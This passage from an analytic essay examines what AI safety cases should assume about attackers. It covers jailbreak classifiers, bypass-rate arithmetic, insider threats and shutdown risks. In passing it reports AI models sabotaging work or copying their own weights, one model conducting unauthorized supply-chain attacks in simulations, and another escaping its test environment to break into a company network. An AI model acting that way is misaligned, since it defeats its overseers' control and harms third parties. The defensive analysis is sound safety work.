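The code is much stricter about insiders. Its list of possible threats includes senior managers, disgruntled employees, infiltrators, and AI models that might sabotage work or copy their own weights out of the company. Signatories have to check the backgrounds of people who could reach unreleased weights, isolate models from other systems, and check training data for tampering. They therefore cannot assume that everyone inside wants the system to work (assumption 7).

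| Question | Clymer and colleagues | AI Security Institute | European Commission code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | A novice working alone | The developer decides | For theft, a group comparable to ten professionals; for misuse, whoever fits the risk |
| What do they know? | No more about the safeguards than the red team | The developer decides | Testers must match misusers' skill at drawing out a model's abilities; outside thieves start without access |
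| How much time and money do they have? | More than two weeks, under $30,000 | The developer decides | For theft, several months and up to €1 million |
| Do insiders count? | Not discussed | The developer decides | Yes, including AI models |
| Does theft of the model count? | Outsiders are unlikely to remove safeguards | Outside the scope | Yes, until the developer publishes or deletes the weights |
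| How fast must the developer react? | Repair within a month of identifying the risk | The developer decides | Report a serious cyber breach within five days of learning that the model was involved |
| When does the claim expire? | When forecast risk nears the threshold | At regular reassessments | When its stated conditions fail, with updates at least every six months for the most capable models |

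The two budgets in the table describe different attacks, since the novice wants harmful answers from the assistant and the professionals want to steal the model. The code doesn't specify a budget for attackers who try to jailbreak a model, though it requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and requires developers to test this.

The five-day limit starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved in the breach, so an intruder could stay hidden for a year without the developer missing the deadline. The code requires systems for detecting intruders and a team to respond to their alerts, but it sets no time limit for them to succeed.

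The rules on expiry are more demanding. In its report on a model, a developer must name the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its argument, and it must update the report if one of them occurs. This directly addresses the assumption that the past record predicts the future (assumption 4).

However, developers can skip the six-monthly update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed. This exemption partly brings the assumption back, because attackers may have learned a great deal about an unchanged model in six months. A developer that knows about a new attack must still update its report if the attack seriously undermines the argument, but it no longer has a fixed date to look for new attacks.

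If the risk becomes unacceptable, the code expects developers to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Developers can do this while people use the model through the developer's servers, but they can't stop people from using a model whose weights they have already downloaded (assumption 8).

### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish a system card or model card with each major release, describing how they tested the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, considers attackers with a "basic technical background". Other developers have assumed similar attackers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 based its "high" threshold for biological and chemical weapons on the help a model could give novices, and Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 referred to actors with few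 resources.

Starting with novices is reasonable because AI may help them most and they far outnumber experts. But a safeguard that delays a novice by several weeks may delay a skilled team by only a day.

Anthropic reports that testers found no "critical severity jailbreak" in the September models. Like any clean test record, this is evidence of how well the models resist attackers who resemble the testers and work for about as long.

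Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a jailbreak technique used on an earlier version prompted American export controls, and that a new classifier blocks it "in over 99% of cases". If 1% of attempts succeed, 69 independent attempts give an even chance of getting through at least once, though Anthropic may ban the user long before that. The 99% figure also applies only to the old technique, not to one designed to avoid the classifier.

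Anthropic also offers different safeguards to different customers. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. This lets researchers work without constant refusals, but it moves part of the defence from the model to the checks on applicants. The safety of Mythos depends on approved organizations having no hostile employees and losing no passwords (assumption 7).

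A single claim about "the model" therefore cannot cover both versions. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, recommends that developers judge their safeguards separately for each major way they offer a model. It also recommends extra oversight wherever a developer relaxes restrictions for trusted researchers.

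Some safety cases need no safeguards because the model is not capable enough to be dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this an inability safety case and distinguishes it from one that relies on mitigations.

An inability case assumes that attackers will get no more out of the model than the developer's testers did. But an attacker may retrain the model, connect it to better tools, or find a better way to ask. The EU code makes this assumption explicit by requiring testers to be at least as good as the relevant attackers at drawing out what a model can do. Even a good test may give little warning about the next model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

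### Why developers assume weaker attackers

Developers have good reasons not to prepare every safeguard for the strongest possible attacker. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious tests risk "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. The EU code requires effort proportionate to the risk. It exempts a model from its security rules if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would gain little from stealing the exempted model.

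Strict safeguards also block honest users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. The model still refuses dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If most of the removed blocks had stopped only students and doctors, the change did little harm to security. But attackers can now send many requests that the old safeguards would have stopped, so red-team results from before August no longer describe the current system.

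Published assumptions are also thin because some details are confidential. The AI Security Institute accepts that developers may withhold commercially sensitive details from some parties. Under the EU code, regulators receive the full report on a model, while the public version is a summary that omits trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would weaken the safeguards. The code therefore does not assume that sharing knowledge of weaknesses always helps (assumption 6).

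This is a sensible compromise for a classifier's settings or an unrepaired jailbreak, but a less convincing reason to hide the attacker's assumed budget. The EU code publishes such a figure, and so do Clymer and colleagues. An attacker who reads that a defence assumes a €1 million budget learns how much to exceed, but customers and outside experts cannot judge the claim without knowing roughly what budget it covers.

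### From documents to practice

A comparison of documents shows what developers have promised or what others have asked of them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from other dangerous industries. They wanted to know what the frameworks commit each company to do, because new laws increasingly rely on these frameworks to hold companies to account.

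A company may ignore a detailed framework under pressure to release a model, or have an excellent security team despite a vague one. To judge a company's security in practice, an outsider would need records of how long repairs took, unannounced tests, and access to the staff who respond to alerts. The EU code provides for some of this through outside security reviews and frequent red-teaming "as appropriate". According to GovAI's report, current evaluations concentrate on safeguards in the model and do not cover the whole defence, which includes access controls and monitoring after release.

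A company that follows its framework exactly may still be poorly defended if the framework describes the wrong attacker or the wrong measures. Many American nuclear plants had this problem with their security plans in the 1990s.

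## What an AI safety case should assume about hostile pressure

A developer is less likely to prepare for the wrong attacker if its safety case replaces each of the eight peacetime assumptions with one that allows for an adversary. No regulator requires the full set of replacements proposed here. They are inferences from the records of guard forces, warships, jamming, break-ins and machine-learning experiments. Producing the evidence that each one requires takes money or time, or makes the system less useful.

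### Eight replacement assumptions

1. Someone may choose the failures and their timing. Testers should report the worst result they can find for each kind of harmful behaviour, as well as the average over ordinary use. They should also run some tests at awkward moments, such as a holiday weekend or the day of a new release. Skilled testers are expensive, and their result needs a record of how hard they tried.

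2. One method may defeat all the safeguards, unless testers have tried joint attacks and failed. Testers need a description of every layer and permission to attack all of them together. Developers can also measure whether the layers make the same mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, paired a detector that reads a model's internal activity with one that reads the conversation. The judgements of these two detectors were less alike than those of two conversation readers, and the pair stopped more attacks than either did alone. This comparison used stored attacks, so it does not show that an adaptive attacker would need a separate trick for each layer. Building safeguards of different kinds also costs more than copying one.

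3. Anyone who can write to an input may forge it. The developer should list who can alter each source the system reads, and have testers forge several sources at once. It should also keep at least one check that bypasses those sources, such as phoning a supplier before changing its bank details. Each check slows down work that the AI was supposed to speed up.

4. A clean record covers only the attackers, methods and version that testers tried, and it expires. Each claim needs an end date, and testers have to attack the system with new methods before then. The developer therefore has to pay for a permanent red team, and customers may find that a claim they relied on has lapsed.

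5. A successful attack may give no warning. To learn how long one could go unnoticed, a red team can use a bypass without telling the staff who watch for misuse, and time their response. Better detection usually means storing and examining more of users' conversations, which reduces privacy and causes more false alarms.

6. Adversaries may read reports of weaknesses. The developer should record who can see each unrepaired weakness and how long the repair takes. Secrecy has a cost too, because fewer people can help with the repair.

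7. Someone inside, or someone with an insider's password, may want the system to fail. With management's permission, a trusted employee can test this by trying to switch off a safeguard or copy the model. Majumdar and colleagues report that most AI experts overlook insider risks. Requiring two people to approve every change is an obvious defence, but it slows urgent repairs, and an atmosphere of suspicion may discourage staff from reporting their own mistakes.

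8. Stopping may be dangerous or impossible, or it may be what the attacker wants. The developer and its customers need to practise stopping, including after a false alarm that the red team has caused, and to show that essential work can continue. A power company that plans to switch off an AI controller in an emergency has to keep paying people who can run the equipment by hand.

Some of these replacements conflict. For example, two-person approval protects against insiders but leaves a known bypass open for longer. A developer has to know which attackers matter most to choose between them.

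### Naming the attackers

An AI safety case could include its own version of a design basis threat, with several named classes of attacker.

Developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or inconsistent, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University (Zhang, 2026). Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would fix the description before testing begins, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer could see which attacks failed and then define its attacker as someone who would have tried only those.

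Zhang's list describes an attacker's resources but not the attacker's access to the system. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) classifies attackers as outsiders, users or suppliers. It also considers how much they know about the system, what they want, and how long the effects of their attacks last. A safety case should also state whether attackers can adapt. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) sorts attackers by access and assumes they can repeat an attack but not adapt it. This keeps its assessments consistent, but it excludes the adaptive search that broke most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested.

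The four properties of skill, budget, access and persistence are probably enough for a first version. The entries in this example are illustrative, and a developer would have to justify its own.

| Attacker class | Skill | Budget | Access at the start | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misuser | Follows published instructions | Under $1,000 | One ordinary account | Days |
| Criminal group | Adapts known attacks, with help from AI | Up to $1 million | Many accounts, stolen passwords, emails and web pages the system reads | Months |
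| Insider | Knows the safeguards | Little | Staff permissions | Months or years |
| State service | Finds new flaws and recruits insiders | No practical limit | Suppliers and staff | Years |

For each of the four classes, a developer would say which harms it prevents, which it only limits, and which it makes no claim about. It does not have to claim that it can defeat all four. The standard should rise with the harm the system could do. Bunn, writing about nuclear guards, says that American nuclear weapons sites have to defeat a larger threat than power plants do, while some low-risk sites have no set threat. Likewise, a chatbot that suggests recipes needs less protection than an agent that can make payments. At the top of the scale, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) assumes that governments will try to steal or sabotage models that can automate AI research.

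Some authors also count the model itself as a possible insider, because a model that has learned unintended goals or been tampered with could misuse the access its work requires. The AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a model that escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into another company's network.

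### When $168 buys an expert's skill

The classes in the table would soon be out of date because attackers can increasingly buy skill. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

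Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the harder network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

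The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives 95% confidence that its success rate under those conditions is above 78%. The test therefore does not show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company.

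Results on other targets are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra had a 39% success rate on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level. The tests did not include GPT-6.2 Astra.

Even so, a safety case can no longer assume that an attacker with little training has little skill. In their pathogen example, Clymer and colleagues gave the novice a budget of less than $30,000. That would pay for nearly 180 runs at the median cost, if the novice could get such a model without safeguards.

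Attackers may not have to wait long for a capable model without safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute warns that this gap does not predict how soon open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

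Prices are also falling. In September 2026, Roodman and Bye estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. At that rate, the $168 attack would cost about $13 after one year. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games rather than hacking, and they caution against treating the figures as exact. They also found that prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score.

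Forecasts of AI hacking ability have lagged behind actual progress. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the AI Security Institute tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too.

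A rule for revising the attacker classes should therefore combine a schedule with events that require an immediate review. A review every three months would let the price of an attack roughly halve in between, if Roodman and Bye's estimate applies to hacking. With the EU code's six-month updates, it would fall by a factor of about 3.6. The developer should also revise the classes at once in any of these cases:

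- a public test shows that a model can do something the safety case treats as beyond a particular class;
- an open-weight model reaches that ability;
- attackers in a real incident exceed the description of their class.

Bunn similarly recommended that dangerous sites at least be able to stop attackers as capable as those who have already struck elsewhere. After a class is revised, old test results would no longer support claims about it. Weakening a class should require an outside reviewer's agreement, because a developer under commercial pressure has an obvious reason to weaken it. The main drawback of this rule is frequent retesting, and small developers may have to share testers or limit what their systems can do.

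### Ten bypasses a year

Even with the right attacker class, a good test result may permit a surprising number of successful attacks. Suppose a red team spends 2,000 hours attacking an AI assistant and finds two complete bypasses, methods that defeat all its safeguards. That suggests one bypass per 1,000 hours. If real attackers of similar skill spend 10,000 hours a year on the assistant, the developer should expect

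10,000 × (2 / 2,000) = 10 bypasses a year

Finding none would still leave a 95% upper bound of about 3 / 2,000 bypasses per hour, or 15 a year, by the same reasoning as for other clean test records. Finding two also leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose each bypass stays open for three days before the developer repairs it, and no two are open at the same time.

| Red team's result | Bypasses a year | Days of exposure |
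|---|---|---|
| Two found, best estimate | 10 | 30 |
| None found, 95% upper bound | 15 | 45 |
| Two found, 95% upper bound | About 31 | About 93 |

To claim with 95% confidence that bypasses will average less than one a year, the red team would need to work about 30,000 hours without finding any. At 2,000 hours per person per year, that is a year's work for 15 people, and the system would probably change before they finished.

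Cunningham and colleagues estimate that people spent 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's newest detectors. The attackers found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work, but no method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. This result implies an upper bound of about 17 complete bypasses per 10,000 hours of attack. The defence is strong by current standards, but the test cannot support a claim that nobody will get through.

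The safety case therefore has to rest on quick detection, quick repair and limited damage. Detection can matter most, because exposure starts when an attacker first uses the bypass, not when the developer hears about it. If detection takes 30 days and repair another three, ten bypasses in a year add up to 330 days of exposure. Some of these periods would overlap, but if the bypasses start at random times, at least one would be open on about 217 days of the year.

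Damage limits help even when detection is slow. Suppose the assistant can make payments, and an attacker with a bypass takes the maximum every day for 30 days. The total loss is $30,000 if the limit for the whole system is $1,000 a day, and $3 million if it is $100,000 a day. A tester can check such a limit without estimating how many bypasses remain. But the limit has to be enforced outside the model, in software that the bypass does not affect, and it does not help with harms such as leaked secrets, where one success may be enough.

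### What a constant rate hides

The calculation assumes that every hour of attack has the same chance of success. This simplifies the arithmetic but is wrong in several ways.

Attackers vary widely in skill, so the developer should report results separately for each class of attacker. Participants in Anthropic's paid testing programme found no universal jailbreak for an earlier version of the detectors, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. One expert with 1,000 hours may find several bypasses even if a thousand beginners who try for an hour each find none.

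Repairs also change the rate. If the red team finds the easiest bypasses and the developer removes them, later ones should take longer to find. But if a repair blocks only one version of an attack, attackers may find variations, as they did against the retrained KataGo. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating a flaw that nobody knows how to fix as a class of weakness, and each working attack as one example of it. A developer that follows this advice would not consider the class fixed after blocking one example.

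Attackers can also share a bypass or save it for later, so an annual average of 30 days doesn't measure how bad the worst day will be. Ten bypasses a year may be manageable if ten people each use one briefly. But one person may publish a method that thousands copy, or a patient group may collect several and use them all on the same day.

The number of attack hours may also rise above 10,000. If AI does the attacking and its price falls 13-fold, the same money buys the equivalent of 130,000 hours, and the expected number of bypasses in the year rises to 130. At three days each, they add up to 390 days of exposure, which is more than the whole year. This extrapolates from general benchmarks to attacks on one system, so it is not a forecast, but it shows why a developer should set the maximum number of attack hours its claim covers and monitor traffic for signs that attackers have exceeded it.

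### When shutdown is safe

If repairs cannot keep up, the developer may have to stop the system. Clymer and colleagues allow for restricting access to their hypothetical assistant in an extreme case. Restricting access is a reasonable fallback for an assistant that helps people write or study, because most users can manage without it for a few days and attackers lose access too. But the developer must control every copy, which rules out this fallback for open-weight models.

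Shutdown is more dangerous when the system is doing something that cannot wait. If an agent stops halfway through moving a hospital's records, staff may be unable to use either the old copy or the new one. Many customers may also depend on the same model, so one shutdown interrupts them all at once, including those that planned to back each other up.

Some attackers want the system to shut down. An intruder benefits if a network-monitoring AI switches itself off, and a rival or an extortionist may only want the service to be unavailable. If a developer promises to stop for a day whenever someone reports a serious bypass, one convincing false report a week would cause 52 days of downtime a year, more than the 30 days of exposure in the worked example. The developer should therefore confirm a report before a full shutdown, unless waiting even an hour could be catastrophic.

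Partial measures often do less harm than shutting down the whole system. The developer can switch off payments, suspend new accounts, return to an earlier version or require a person to approve each action. These measures need testing because an attacker may want to force the system into a weaker fallback. For example, a person who normally approves ten payments a day may stop reading them carefully when there are 500.

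Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practise their response to new risks before release. A useful drill would include customers as well as the developer's staff, and would measure how long essential work could continue without the AI. If a customer's essential work can continue for only two hours and repairs take three days, shutdown is not a fallback for that customer.

### Would every system fail?

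One objection to these assumptions is that no AI system could be shown to be safe under them. Researchers have found ways past nearly every defence they have studied closely, so a safety case that assumes an attacker with unlimited skill and time would always fail, even for systems that do far more good than harm.

This is a good argument against assuming an unlimited attacker, but not against assuming named classes of attacker. A developer could claim that a casual misuser will not get past the safeguards, that a criminal group might do so but could steal no more than $30,000 before staff stopped it, and that the system is not suitable for use where a state service might attack it. Customers could then decide whether that was enough. Bunn describes setting the design basis threat as a political process that balances what operators must pay for security against the remaining risk that society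 must accept. This choice is no easier when a safety case names the classes of attacker, but readers can see what was chosen.

Preparing for advanced attackers can also divert effort from defending against ordinary ones. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, saw no increase in attacks that use previously unknown flaws, probably because flaws that are years old still work. Developers should therefore deal with stolen passwords and known vulnerabilities before they pay for exotic tests. But Sanabria was describing opportunistic criminals, and he wrote in September. A month later, attackers were reportedly trying to exploit the PHP flaws before fixes were available, so a safety case should still cover advanced attackers.

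Competition makes strong security harder for any one company to justify. Stelling and colleagues quote a developer's framework that recommends strong security for models able to automate AI research, even though it would substantially hinder innovation, but says the whole field must adopt it. A company's precautions protect its own model, but they do little to prevent misuse if a competitor's equally capable model is easy to steal. This supports a common minimum set by regulators, but it is a weak reason for a company to claim more protection than it has.

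### Would publishing the threat help attackers?

Publishing the type of attacker a safety case assumes could show criminals which systems are defended only against amateurs. The problem is worse if each developer chooses which attacker to assume, because criminals can compare the assumptions and pick the weakest system. A common minimum for all systems with similar capabilities would reveal less about any one of them.

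Developers could also publish only a general description of the attacker and deposit the full one with a regulator before testing, so that they couldn't change it afterwards. This would keep most of the benefit of Zhang's proposal without giving attackers the details.

Too much secrecy can prevent outsiders from checking a security standard, as it did for American nuclear plants. Bunn wrote that the threat these plants had to defeat after 2003 was classified, but was reportedly far smaller than the four teams that attacked on 11 September 2001. Outsiders could only suspect that the standard was too low.

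### Could security crowd out safety?

Ordinary errors may well cause more harm than attacks. Suppose an assistant answers ten million requests a day and makes a seriously harmful mistake once in a million. That is 3,650 mistakes a year, compared with ten bypasses in the worked example. If each bypass does no more harm than one mistake, the developer should spend most of its effort on preventing mistakes. If a bypass lets someone empty thousands of accounts, preventing bypasses may deserve most of the effort instead.

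Safeguards against attackers can also obstruct ordinary users. An earlier version of Anthropic's detectors refused 0.38% of real requests, which would be 38,000 of the assistant's ten million a day. The latest version that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused 0.05%, or 5,000. Some of those refusals may have been correct. The improvement shows that engineers can make safeguards less disruptive, but 5,000 refusals a day could still affect people with urgent medical questions.

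Many measures protect against both attacks and accidents. A payment limit restricts the damage from a thief or a misplaced decimal point, and being able to restore an earlier version helps after a poisoned update or a faulty one. Other measures involve a trade-off, like the reinforced cockpit door that kept a captain out. Developers should therefore keep testing on ordinary inputs after each security change and report whether errors, refusals or delays have increased. If a new safeguard prevents ten attacks a year but causes a hundred equally serious accidents, they should count it as a loss in the safety case.
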